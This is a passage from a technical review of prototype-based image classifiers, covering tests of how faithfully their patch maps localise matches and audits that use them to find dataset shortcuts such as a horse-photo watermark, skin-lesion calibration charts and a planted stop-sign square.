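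In a horse photograph with a photographer's watermark, ProtoPNet's heatmap for one prototype covers the lower left corner, which contains both grass and the watermark's lettering. The PRP map concentrates on the lettering. Someone who saw only the heatmap could easily have thought the prototype responded to grass and missed the watermark. Gautam and colleagues also tested PRP on stop signs with a planted artefact, and it highlighted the artefact for prototypes whose heatmaps did not.

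PRP also has weaknesses that follow from its formulas. It gives more of the similarity score to channels that match more closely, but a close match doesn't mean that the channel represents something visible. If a fourth channel in the example were zero in both the embedding and the prototype, the similarity score would stay the same, but with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ this channel would receive more than 98% of it. On the prototype's own training photograph, all the differences are zero, so PRP splits the score equally among the channels, whatever they represent. PRP also leaves out inputs that lowered a unit's value. Its maps are more detailed than enlarged ones, but only a test on the network can show whether they are more accurate.

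### Deleting the most important pixels

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested whether the maps for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree identify the pixels that produce a match with a prototype. If a map does, blackening those pixels should destroy the match. They ranked a photograph's pixels by their importance in the map, blackened the top 0.1%, and measured the similarity at the same cell again. They repeated this in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the photograph, which is about the area of one cell. The score is the average share of the original similarity that remains, so a lower score indicates a better map.

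They compared enlargement with PRP and with SmoothGrad, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the answer over ten noisy copies of the photograph. A random map served as a baseline. The photographs came from CUB and from Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models. ProtoPNet received the CUB photographs cropped to the bird, while ProtoTree received them whole. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the prototypes' own training photographs and the second for test photographs, all with a ResNet-50 backbone:

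| Network and photographs | Enlargement | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

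Enlargement did worst of the three methods in every row. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, blackening the pixels it ranked highest left 98% of the similarity, which was hardly better than blackening random pixels. In an example from *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the study, blackening the top 1% of pixels according to SmoothGrad cut the similarity to 2% of its original value. Blackening the top 0.5% according to PRP had the same effect, while blackening the pixels chosen by enlargement had almost no effect.

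The figures can be compared within a row but not between the two networks, because the networks convert distance into similarity differently. The distance is zero on a prototype's own training photograph. If blackening some pixels raises the squared distance to 0.1, ProtoPNet's score falls from 9.21 to 2.40, or 26% of its original value, while ProtoTree's similarity, $e^{-d^2}$, falls only to 90%. This difference probably explains part of ProtoTree's high figures, though not why enlargement does so little better than chance.

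Xu-Darme and colleagues also extended the deletions to 10% of the photograph, using PRP's ranking. The similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the pixels were black with a ResNet-50, but only at around 7% with a VGG-19. They take this percentage as a rough estimate of the area a prototype depends on. The VGG-19 has the smaller theoretical receptive field, so that size is a poor guide to how much of the photograph affects a match. The test can underestimate the area, since blackening an eye may ruin a match that depends on the whole head.

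### Biases that come from the drawing

A poorly placed box can make a network seem to rely on background, such as branches, when it doesn't. To measure this, Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird outlines included in CUB and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With enlargement, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs were background. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, leaving only one background prototype.

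The choice of drawing method mattered much less for ProtoPNet, probably because almost any box on a cropped photograph includes part of the bird. With a ResNet-50, 2.1% of its prototypes were background according to enlargement and 1.4% according to PRP. With a VGG-19, the figures were 15.4% and 10.0%, so some prototypes appeared to be background with either method.

Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that only 0.5% of ProtoTree's patches are actually irrelevant, but their data support a weaker claim. A patch that is 90% branch and 10% bird counts as relevant under their threshold. Also, the prototypes kept 78% of their similarity on average after the pixels that PRP ranked highest were blackened, so much of each match depended on lower-ranked pixels, some of which may well show branches. The study does show that a box on a branch is not evidence that the network ignores the bird.

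The watermark in the horse photograph is an example of the opposite error, in which a vague map hides a real artefact. More accurate maps would show that some prototypes that look suspicious are reasonable, and that some that look reasonable respond to artefacts.

### Changing everything outside the box

If a box contains everything that matters for a match, changing the rest of the photograph should have no effect. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this on the CUB test photographs. For each photograph they took the most strongly activated prototype and drew its box at the 90th percentile instead of the 95th, which gives a larger box and leaves less to change. They then altered the pixels outside it in 40 small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the prototype's activation.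 This is an adversarial attack, meaning a change designed to mislead the network. They measured four effects:

- Location change is the percentage of the combined area of the old and new boxes that the two don't share. It is 0 if the box stays put and 100 if the boxes no longer overlap.
- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's activation falls.
- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from wrong classes that now have a higher activation than the original one.
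- Accuracy change is the drop in the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call compensation. During training, the network processes each photograph a second time with everything outside one prototype's high-activation region blacked out, and an extra loss penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. They combine this with masking, which covers between one and six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs. The table shows the results with a ResNet-34 backbone, using the version of the remedy that worked best for each network:

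| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| with compensation | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| with compensation | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 → 76.0 |
| with compensation | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 → 77.4 |
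| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 → 70.4 |
| with compensation | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 → 78.0 |

ProtoPNet lost nearly a quarter of its activation, although no pixel inside the box had changed. ProtoTree lost 12 points of accuracy. TesNet was the most robust of the four, even after Sacha and colleagues removed its special loss terms. They suspect this is because TesNet measures similarity with a product instead of a function of distance. ProtoPNet's similarity measure uses a logarithm that is steep for close matches, which would certainly exaggerate the loss of activation.

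These are worst cases. Small adversarial changes can mislead ordinary image classifiers too, and no real photograph contains a background designed to suppress one prototype. The results prove that pixels outside the box can change a match, but they don't measure how much an ordinary branch or signature changes it. The deletion test comes closer to measuring this because it doesn't search for the most damaging change.

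Compensation made the boxes of three networks more reliable without reducing their accuracy, although the extra loss lengthened training by about 40%. Much of the improvement came from masking, which adds almost no training time. With masking alone, ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 5.0% and its accuracy on unaltered photographs rose to 78.6%. ProtoPool hardly benefited from either.

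Compensation makes a network's boxes more reliable, but it can't guarantee that they are accurate, because the receptive fields stay the same. It also doesn't discourage prototypes from matching artefacts. A prototype that matched only a signature would pass the test perfectly, though its box would be on the signature, where a user could notice it.

### Limiting what a cell can depend on

To guarantee that a prototype responds only to the located region, the model needs a backbone whose cells cannot depend on pixels outside it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such a backbone, BagNet, by replacing many of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, which process each cell separately and so don't widen the receptive field. In the three versions they trained, a cell depends on a square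 of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. BagNet computes class scores for every square without using prototypes, then averages the scores over the photograph, so each square's contribution can be calculated exactly and doesn't depend on the other squares.

Using 17-pixel squares, BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, and using 33-pixel squares, it did so for 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. BagNet was also slower, processing 155 photographs per second compared with ResNet-50's 570, because it has to keep a much finer grid.

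BagNet can show the patches that count most towards a class, and the evidence is certain to lie inside them. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The fish can't have contributed to a patch's score unless part of it is inside the patch, whereas with an ordinary network, a box on the fingers would leave open whether the fish beside them had produced the match.

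Carmichael and colleagues applied the same idea to prototypes in PixPNet. They wrote an algorithm that calculates the exact receptive field of every cell in any backbone, and cut standard backbones off at an earlier layer, where the fields are smaller. PixPNet draws a prototype's patch as the whole receptive field of the matching cell. For a heatmap, each pixel gets the highest similarity of any cell whose field includes it. The accuracies below are for uncropped CUB photographs:

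| Backbone and last block used | Average receptive field (% of photograph) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| VGG-19, fourth | 22.8 | 77.1 |
| VGG-16, fifth | 52.5 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19, fifth | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| ResNeXt, third | 100 | 81.8 |

The model scores 6.5 points lower when the field shrinks from the whole photograph to a tenth of it. Some of this drop may come from having fewer layers and a different backbone. A tenth of the photograph is a square about 70 pixels on a side, which can hold a bird's head in most photographs while excluding a signature in the corner.

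Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototypical part network that truly localises to image parts. This fits the less accurate versions in the first two rows, but not the most accurate one. That version's average receptive field is 100% of the image, so the correct box around any of its patches is the entire photograph. With the VGG-19 cut after the fifth block, the box would still cover most of the photograph.

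These accuracies are hard to compare with ProtoPNet's. Chen and colleagues report 72.7% for a VGG-19 on uncropped photographs, below PixPNet's 80.1%, but PixPNet also uses cosine similarity and a different training procedure. Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code of ProtoPNet and its successors lets accuracy on the test photographs influence training, which may inflate those networks' reported accuracies.

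To compare drawing methods, they used a test from Gautam and colleagues that reverses the deletion test. It starts from random pixels and restores the photograph's pixels in order of importance. For the VGG-13 in the table, restoring 13% of the pixels in the order given by PixPNet's map was enough to recover the original similarity, compared with 84% for the enlarged map. PRP did better than enlargement in all of Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparisons, but its results here were mixed. On a scale where 1 is about the best possible, PRP scored 0.95 against enlargement's 0.88 on a ResNet-18, but 0.34 against 0.42 on a ResNet-50.

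A correct box doesn't show which of the pixels inside it contributed to the match. If the box contains both a sparrow's head and a twig, the user can't tell from PixPNet's output which of them produced the match. Smaller boxes reduce this uncertainty, but they also exclude features that only exist at a larger scale, such as the proportions of a bird's body.

### Patch embeddings in a vision transformer

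Removing the later layers of a vision transformer doesn't shrink the receptive field of its patch embeddings, because self-attention lets each embedding draw on the whole image from the first layer onward. Networks such as ProtoViT still show users the patch at the embedding's own position, on the assumption that the embedding mainly describes that patch.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested a closely related assumption, that each patch embedding describes its own position in the image. A transformer classifier normally computes class scores by applying its final layer to the class token, the vector that summarises the image. The researchers instead applied that layer to each patch embedding, usually taken from the second-to-last layer of the network, and recorded the score for the correct class. If the assumption holds, patches on an elephant should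 score higher for "elephant" than those around it. Schaffer and colleagues compared the average scores of patches on and around the object for every photograph in PartImageNet++, a dataset with outlines of the objects.

In 19 of 25 classifiers, the object scored higher than the background in more than two thirds of the photographs, and in most of these classifiers it did so in over 95%. Two classifiers showed no clear tendency. In the other four the pattern was reversed, with the background scoring higher in at least 85% of photographs. It was also reversed in every contrastive model tested, such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. The reversed classifiers still labelled photographs accurately, so this problem can't be detected from accuracy alone.

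They also prove that training need not favour either pattern. They construct a small transformer with one attention layer and an adjustable number $\alpha$. The network classifies simple artificial images as well as possible whenever $\alpha$ is positive or at most −1, and its class scores are identical in all these cases. But the patch with the object scores higher on average than the background when $\alpha$ is positive, and lower when $\alpha$ is at most −1. Training compares only the class scores with the labels, so it can't distinguish the two patterns. In experiments with larger networks and artificial images, the same data sometimes led to different patterns depending on the random starting point.

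The study's results undermine the assumption that information about an object must be stored at the object's position. A prototype trained with class labels may come to match whichever embeddings best indicate the class, and in some transformers those could be at background positions. Users would then see a square of grass even though the match depends on the elephant. However, the study doesn't involve prototypes or measure how much information moves between patches. A patch on the elephant could score low for "elephant" and still have an embedding that describes an ear, which a prototype could match.

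The pattern also varies between models in the same family. With the base version of DINOv2, the backbone in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the object scored higher in 94.4% of photographs, but with the large version it did so in only 63.5%. In the large version's second-to-last layer, animals tended towards the reversed pattern, while other objects showed no clear tendency. A check on one backbone or one kind of object therefore doesn't carry over to another. Sacha and colleagues tested their attack only on convolutional backbones, though researchers could also run it on transformers because it needs only the network's gradients.

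## Artefacts found in real datasets

A user can search a classifier's patches for artefacts in four steps:

1. List the patches with the largest weights for a class, with several training photographs for each.
2. Mark any that show something that doesn't belong to the class.
3. Count how often each marked feature occurs in every class.
4. Remove the feature from photographs that have it, add it to photographs that don't, and measure how the predictions change.

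Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of horses and 9,000 of other things, and a horse classifier uses four features (all numbers invented):

| Feature | Weight for "horse" | Horse photographs with it | Other photographs with it | Share of appearances that are horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 3 | 700 | 180 | 80% |
| Rider | 1.5 | 400 | 720 | 36% |
| Fence | 1 | 450 | 540 | 45% |
| Watermark | 4 | 180 | 0 | 100% |

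The watermark has the largest weight because only horse photographs in this dataset have one, although fewer than a fifth of them do. Ranking the features by average contribution (the weight times the share of horse photographs with the feature) puts the muzzle first at 2.1 and the watermark well behind at 0.72. A rare artefact could easily be overlooked in a list of a hundred features ranked this way, so it helps to check the ranking by weight as well.

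The counts don't distinguish an artefact from a good feature, since muzzles also occur mostly in horse photographs. A person has to decide which features are part of a horse. The counts also describe only the dataset, not the model, so the last step of the procedure is to alter photographs.

### The horse watermark

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. Its organisers collected them automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants noticed the watermarks for many years. Lapuschkin and colleagues report the watermark on about a fifth of the horse photographs, and Gautam and colleagues report it on 15 to 20%.

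The classifier that relied on the watermark used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local features of an image. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the mark out of horse photographs, the classifier's "horse" prediction weakened considerably, while that of a neural network trained on the same data hardly changed. Adding the mark to a correctly labelled photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari test is more informative because it shows that the mark can produce the label without any horse in the picture.

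They also clustered the classifier's heatmaps for all the horse photographs and found four ways it classified a picture as "horse". One used the horse and rider, and another used wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two used the watermark, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones, probably because the watermark's position differs between them.

The ProtoPNet that Gautam and colleagues trained on the same dataset, with ten prototypes for "horse", also learned the watermark. Its enlarged heatmap couldn't separate the lettering from the grass, but the PRP map could. On a new photograph, the heatmap spread across the whole picture, while the PRP map again marked the watermark. Gautam and colleagues used the PRP maps to sort the useful horse prototypes into four groups: the horse's face, its legs, a rider and the watermark.

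These maps are good evidence that a prototype matches the watermark, but they don't measure how much the match adds to the horse score. Measuring that would require cutting out the mark, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

A third kind of model also picked up the mark. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a network trained to tell horse photographs, treated as unusual, from ImageNet pictures, treated as ordinary. The network's heatmaps highlighted watermarks in the lower left corner. The neural network that ignored the mark had been pretrained on other photographs, which may have given it better horse features to use instead. But ProtoPNet's backbone is normally pretrained too, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

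### Skin lesions and bones

The most thorough audit with patches is of medical images. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on four two-class datasets. ISIC contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. MURA contains X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, labelled normal or abnormal. HIP and ANKLE contain X-rays from a Dutch hospital, with and without fractures.

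| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in use | Found per image | Suspect features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 94.1 | 119 | 13.8 | Coloured calibration charts |
| MURA | 82.1 | 75 | 7.6 | Rotated text |
| HIP | 94.0 | 99 | 7.4 | Emergency-room view, text in a corner |
| ANKLE | 77.3 | 29 | 2.5 | Casts and splints |

A person can look through 29 or even 119 prototypes in an afternoon, which is hardly true of ProtoPNet's 2,000 for CUB.

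Some of the suspect features pointed to mistakes in the data. The ankle network had a prototype for casts and splints that counted towards "fracture". X-rays with casts come from follow-up visits, which the hospital had meant to exclude, so Nauta and colleagues recommend removing the images in which this prototype appears. In MURA, a prototype for metal parts in the hand matched an X-ray labelled "normal". Metal counts as abnormal in that dataset, so the label was wrong.

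PIP-Net learns its prototypes before training on labels, so some of them represent things that don't help with classification. One responded to text in the upper right corner of a few hip X-rays. The final classifier didn't use it, but a hospital could use such a prototype to check that no names remain on its images.

Other prototypes were harder to judge, even with a trauma surgeon's help. The most influential hip-fracture prototype always matched the joint between the thigh bone and its socket, although the fracture is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines in these patches may be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which, like fractures, become more common with age. An auditor would have to decide whether a sign of age is an acceptable reason to predict a fracture. For unknown reasons, a few ankle prototypes with small weights matched soft tissue of no apparent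 medical relevance.

Most of the influential prototypes for "abnormal" in MURA showed plates, screws and artificial joints. These fit the label, but they are signs that a doctor has already treated the patient. A network that relied on them could do well on this dataset and still miss new fractures.

### Confirming and correcting the skin-lesion shortcut

Nauta and colleagues chose the ISIC dataset because it contains a known shortcut. About half of its benign images include elliptical colour-calibration charts, and none of the malignant ones do. The experiment therefore tests whether PIP-Net's prototypes reveal a known artefact, not whether a user would have discovered it.

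To find the prototypes involved, they used existing outlines of the charts. They counted a prototype as chart-related if at least 20% of the image patches where it appeared overlapped a chart, and 43 prototypes qualified. They then pasted charts into the malignant test images, and finally set the weights of the chart-related prototypes to zero. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly:

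| Test images | Original network | Chart prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| All except those with charts | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Benign, with charts | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with charts pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |

Pasting charts into images of 361 malignant lesions reduced the number that the network recognised from 242 to 33. In clinical use, a chart beside a malignant lesion could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy on the ordinary test images did not reveal this problem, because charts appear there only beside benign lesions and so always help.

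Covering parts of the lesions can't be the main reason the pasted charts lowered accuracy, since the corrected network saw the same altered images and still recognised 65.7% of them. Covered lesions, unusual-looking edits and any remaining reliance on charts together lowered its accuracy by at most 3.6 points.

PIP-Net gave one malignant image with a pasted chart 271.7 points for benign and 48.1 for malignant. Disabling the chart prototypes corrected the classification by reducing the benign score to 0.2, while the malignant score stayed the same.

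The corrected network still classified benign images with charts easily, although the average number of prototypes found in them dropped from 13.6 to 2.6. The network had evidently learned real signs of benign lesions as well as the charts.

The correction also affected accuracy on images without charts. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.8% on benign images without charts and rose by 2.3 points on unaltered malignant images, which also have none, so the disabled prototypes must have been responding to something else in these images. This is expected under the 20% rule, which allows up to four fifths of a prototype's matches to lie outside the charts.

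### The emergency-room view

Nauta and colleagues discovered a shortcut in a hip-fracture model when they looked through its prototypes. Of the 42 that counted towards "fracture", 20 appeared only in one particular view of the hip. The hospital uses this view in the emergency room for patients who can't move, who very often have a broken hip. In some of the images the edge of the bed is visible.

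When they disabled these prototypes, about half of the images with this view scored zero for both classes, so the network abstained on them. They conclude that the network had based some of its decisions solely on the type of view.

That conclusion may be right, but a prototype that appears only in the emergency-room view could instead be responding to the fracture, which looks different from that angle. In that case, disabling it would also leave the network with no evidence. One could test this by checking how often the 20 prototypes appear in emergency-room images of unbroken hips. If they appear as often there as in emergency-room images of broken hips, they represent the view.

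The result for skin lesions is stronger because it includes images that differ only in the artefact, which is unusual. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, found that 26 of 101 core papers explain predictions by parts or cases, and that only four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful.

PIP-Net doesn't learn every medical dataset well enough for its patches to be worth auditing. In the *MedicalPatchNet* comparison, it made meaningful predictions for only 2 of 14 chest X-ray labels. It did fairly well on "no finding", but for "support devices" it ranked a positive image above a negative one only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

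### Blur, cats and wrong labels in ImageNet

PCX, the post-hoc method that clusters whole predictions, turned up a different mix of problems. Dreyer and colleagues typically looked at eight prototypes per class and found three sorts of problem in ImageNet:

| Problem | Class | What the photographs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Tiger cat | Tigers |
| | Passenger car (of a train) | Buses and cars |
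| | Lacewing (an insect) | Leopard lacewing butterflies |
| | Lynx | Blue lynx ragdoll cats |
| Features that go with the class | Carton | Cats in boxes, a Chinese watermark |
| | Bucket | Cats in buckets |
| | Tennis ball | Dogs |
| | White wolf | Fences |
| Poor images | Milk can, Windsor tie, red-breasted merganser | Blur |
| | Pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) | Soldiers with their heads cropped off |

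The wrong labels probably arose because ImageNet's creators gathered the pictures by searching for the class names. A search for "lacewing" also returns a butterfly with that word in its name.

In one example, the blur shortcut caused an error outside ImageNet. A network classified a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset as a Windsor tie, and PCX showed that blur was the feature the picture had most in common with typical ties. For most of the other features, the evidence is the relevance that PCX calculates. Dreyer and colleagues didn't test those features by editing images, for example by pasting cats into pictures of empty boxes.

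The helmet problem came from training, not from the original photographs. Networks often train on random crops, and some of these cut off the soldiers' heads and helmets, so the network learned to use the uniforms.

The number of prototypes can affect which artefacts they reveal. A small set of prototypes for "carton" showed the watermark, but the cats in boxes appeared only as a cluster of outliers, so someone who looked only at the prototypes would have missed them. The cats got their own prototype when Dreyer and colleagues increased the number.

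### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single class can have several shortcuts that affect different photographs, and an average over the dataset may hide them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for these separately. Their audit needs a suspected attribute, such as the sex of a patient, and three networks. Besides the network under audit, there is one trained to predict the attribute and a reference network trained for the original task on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced. The audit then works as follows:

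1. Compute a heatmap of each network's prediction for the same image, divide it into a grid, and rank the cells by importance. Call the rankings $u$ for the audited network, $v$ for the attribute network and $w$ for the reference.
2. Use linear regression to remove from $u$ and $v$ whatever $w$ can predict, leaving the residuals $r_{u|w}$ and $r_{v|w}$.
3. Correlate the residuals: $\rho = \operatorname{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$. A high value means that the audited network and the attribute network favour the same places, beyond what the task itself explains.
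4. Split the correlation among the cells. Each cell contributes the product of its two standardised residuals.
5. Repeat this with $v$ and $w$ swapped to find the cells that support the intended task, and group images with similar maps.

The fourth step multiplies the two networks' residuals, so a cell with residuals of −1.5 and −1.2 contributes 1.8, the same as a cell with 1.5 and 1.2, even though it was less important to both networks than expected. A bright spot on the resulting map therefore doesn't always mark something the network used, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge.

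The audit was tested on five datasets whose training images had been selected or composed to create strong correlations. The hair-colour network, for instance, was trained on 4,500 blond women and 4,500 men with other hair colours, but only 500 blond men and 500 women with other hair colours. In one group of faces that the audit found, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten showed men, and eight showed people with blond hair. The maps linked the shortcut mainly to clothing and background at the bottom of the picture, and the task to the hair. In chest X-rays with sex as the attribute, the shortcut was concentrated around the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs.

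The groups also helped find errors. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

Masking parts of the images gave mixed results. With a vision transformer that had to tell landbirds from waterbirds, masking an eighth of the picture had these effects:

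| Masked region | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in gap between best and worst subgroup (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Task | −18.5 | +40.3 |
| Random | −2.6 | +12.3 |

The task regions clearly matter. Masking the shortcut regions did not shrink the gap between subgroups, which suggests that the shortcut remained. The shortcut is the land or water behind the bird, and most of it is still visible when an eighth of the picture is masked. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network while strengthening the task regions worked better. It reduced the 41.6-point gap by 9.7 points and raised accuracy by 3.7 points.

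The audit can only test for shortcuts that someone already suspects, so it couldn't have found the horse watermark on its own. It can show where a suspected shortcut operates and whom it affects, and patches may be a good way to find shortcuts to test.

### What patches show well and badly

Patches are best at showing artefacts that fit into a small part of the picture, look different from their surroundings, and appear often enough for a prototype to represent them. Examples include lettering, calibration charts and plaster casts.

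Artefacts that affect the whole picture are harder to see. Two of Achara and colleagues' datasets, one of tissue slides and one of skin lesions, combine images from several sources, which differ in staining, scanner, colour calibration or resolution. Every patch from one source carries traces of these differences, but a person looking at the patch sees tissue or skin. Weakening the shortcut regions alone didn't reliably reduce the gaps between subgroups on these datasets, which is consistent with the traces having no particular location. Some traces, such as those of JPEG compression, may be invisible to people.

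The neural network that ignored the horse watermark used the padding at the edges of images to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had added this padding because the network needed square images, and around aeroplanes it was usually plain blue from the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. A patch of the padding would look like sky, so it would be unlikely to raise suspicion as a feature of the aeroplane class.

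Users can catch some of these artefacts by looking at whole photographs as well as patches. Nauta and colleagues recognised the emergency-room view from the kind of X-ray in which the prototypes appeared. Blur can become obvious when a row of crops has nothing else in common. A more reliable test for colour and image quality is to change the property in all the test images and see whether the predictions change.

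### When no patch looks suspicious

A model may still rely on shortcuts when none of its patches look suspect, even if patches can show the artefact, because people often fail to recognise an artefact when they see it. The horse watermark was visible for years before it was recognised, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the padding, which their clustering method later found. Elhadri and colleagues add that large rectangular patches contain several things at once, which makes it easier for users to see what they expect. For example, users will probably interpret a rectangle with a horse's leg and some lettering as just a leg.

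A patch can also show a reasonable feature while its embedding contains information from elsewhere in the image. Finding no artefacts in one model is weak evidence about another model trained on the same photographs, as the two horse classifiers show.

Users see only a few examples of each prototype, so they can miss an artefact. Suppose a fifth of a prototype's matches are on calibration charts, just enough to meet Nauta and colleagues' rule. Ten matches drawn at random would include no chart 11% of the time, because $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. If only one match in twenty were on a chart, ten random matches would include no chart 60% of the time. Most methods show the strongest matches instead of random ones, so users see the artefact only if it produces some of the strongest matches.

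## Tests with planted artefacts, and attempts to remove them

Nobody has a complete list of the artefacts in a real dataset, so it is hard to tell how many an audit has missed. Researchers can get around this by planting an artefact themselves. If they paste a coloured square onto every training image of one class, they know which pixels a method should point to and can score the method accordingly. They can also test a model on two copies of the same image, with and without the square, to measure how much it relies on the square. But a planted square looks the same every time and stands out from its surroundings, so a method that finds it may still miss a diffuse artefact such as blur.

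### The yellow square on the stop signs

Gautam and colleagues used LISA, a dataset of traffic signs filmed from a moving car, and grouped its 47 kinds of sign into five classes. They pasted a yellow square, like a sticky note, near the bottom of every stop sign in the training set and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class. The network recognised every test stop sign that had the square, but only 6.5% of the same signs without it.

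The researchers first looked for the prototypes responsible for the shortcut in ten enlarged heatmaps. None clearly marked the square, though those of prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to include part of it. They then deleted each prototype and each pair of prototypes in turn. Accuracy on signs with the square fell only when prototype 6 or 8 was deleted, and it fell furthest, to 21.6%, when both were. Since both methods implicated the same two prototypes, a user could reasonably have concluded that deleting them had removed the shortcut.

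Gautam and colleagues then refitted the last layer, as ProtoPNet's training normally does after a change to the prototypes. The table shows the percentage of stop signs classified correctly:

| Test signs | Original network | Prototypes 6 and 8 deleted | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square | 100 | 21.6 | 88.8 |
| Without the square | 6.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |

The refit changed only the weights between prototypes and classes. The two rows use the same signs, so the square must cause the gap of about 50 points after the refit. The square can affect the class scores only through the remaining prototypes, so at least some of them must already have responded to it before the refit.

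The refit didn't help with unmarked signs because every stop sign in the training set had the square, so training never rewarded the network for recognising one without it. The earlier rise from 6.5% to 38.2% is more surprising. Deleting prototypes can only have this effect if they favoured some other class over "stop" on those signs, which is not apparent from their patches.

### Fewer marked signs, and a deliberate attack

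Gautam and colleagues repeated the training with the square on half of the stop signs and then on a fifth of them:

| Training stop signs with the square | Accuracy with the square (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 6.5 |
| Half | 100 | 94.6 |
| A fifth | 99.7 | 95.8 |

When some training signs lacked the square, the network had to learn other features as well, and the shortcut lowered its accuracy by only a few points. In the network trained with half of the signs marked, the enlarged heatmaps suggested that prototypes 4 and 9 showed the square. Deleting these prototypes left accuracy on marked signs at 100%. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell to 93.0% and returned to 94.5% after a refit.

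The PRP maps, which trace a match back to individual pixels, show why the deletion had so little effect. On a test sign with the square, the maps of all ten prototypes highlighted the square, seven strongly and the other three less so. Two of those three prototypes also scored high on random noise, so they had probably learned nothing specific.

These maps don't show that the network needed the square, since it recognised nearly 95% of the signs without it. The same prototypes could also match the lettering or the corners of a sign, so a user who sees a single training patch for such a prototype may learn only part of what it responds to.

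The artefact can also be an attack, known as a backdoor. In another version, Gautam and colleagues put the square on 15% of the training stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The trained network recognised 96.0% of ordinary stop signs but only 1.0% of those with the square. One of the ten speed-limit prototypes appeared to show the square. Deleting that prototype raised accuracy on marked stop signs to 6.5%, and a refit lowered it to 2.5%. According to the PRP maps, almost all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square.

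### Why deleting a prototype isn't enough

A prototype detects a feature from the patch embeddings, and other prototypes can detect the same feature. Deleting a prototype removes only that detector, and the backbone still encodes the feature in the embeddings.

A made-up example with three prototypes for "stop" shows how the shortcut returns:

| Prototype | Activation with the square | Activation without it |
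|---|---|---|
| Square | 6 | 1 |
| Lettering | 2 | 1 |
| Rim | 2 | 1 |

The lettering and rim prototypes respond more strongly when the square is present because the receptive fields of the cells they match include it. Suppose that each prototype has a weight of 1 and that the best rival class always scores 5. The score for "stop" is then:

| Network | With the square | Without it |
|---|---|---|
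| All three prototypes | 10 | 3 |
| Square prototype deleted | 4 | 2 |
| Square prototype deleted, other weights doubled by a refit | 8 | 4 |

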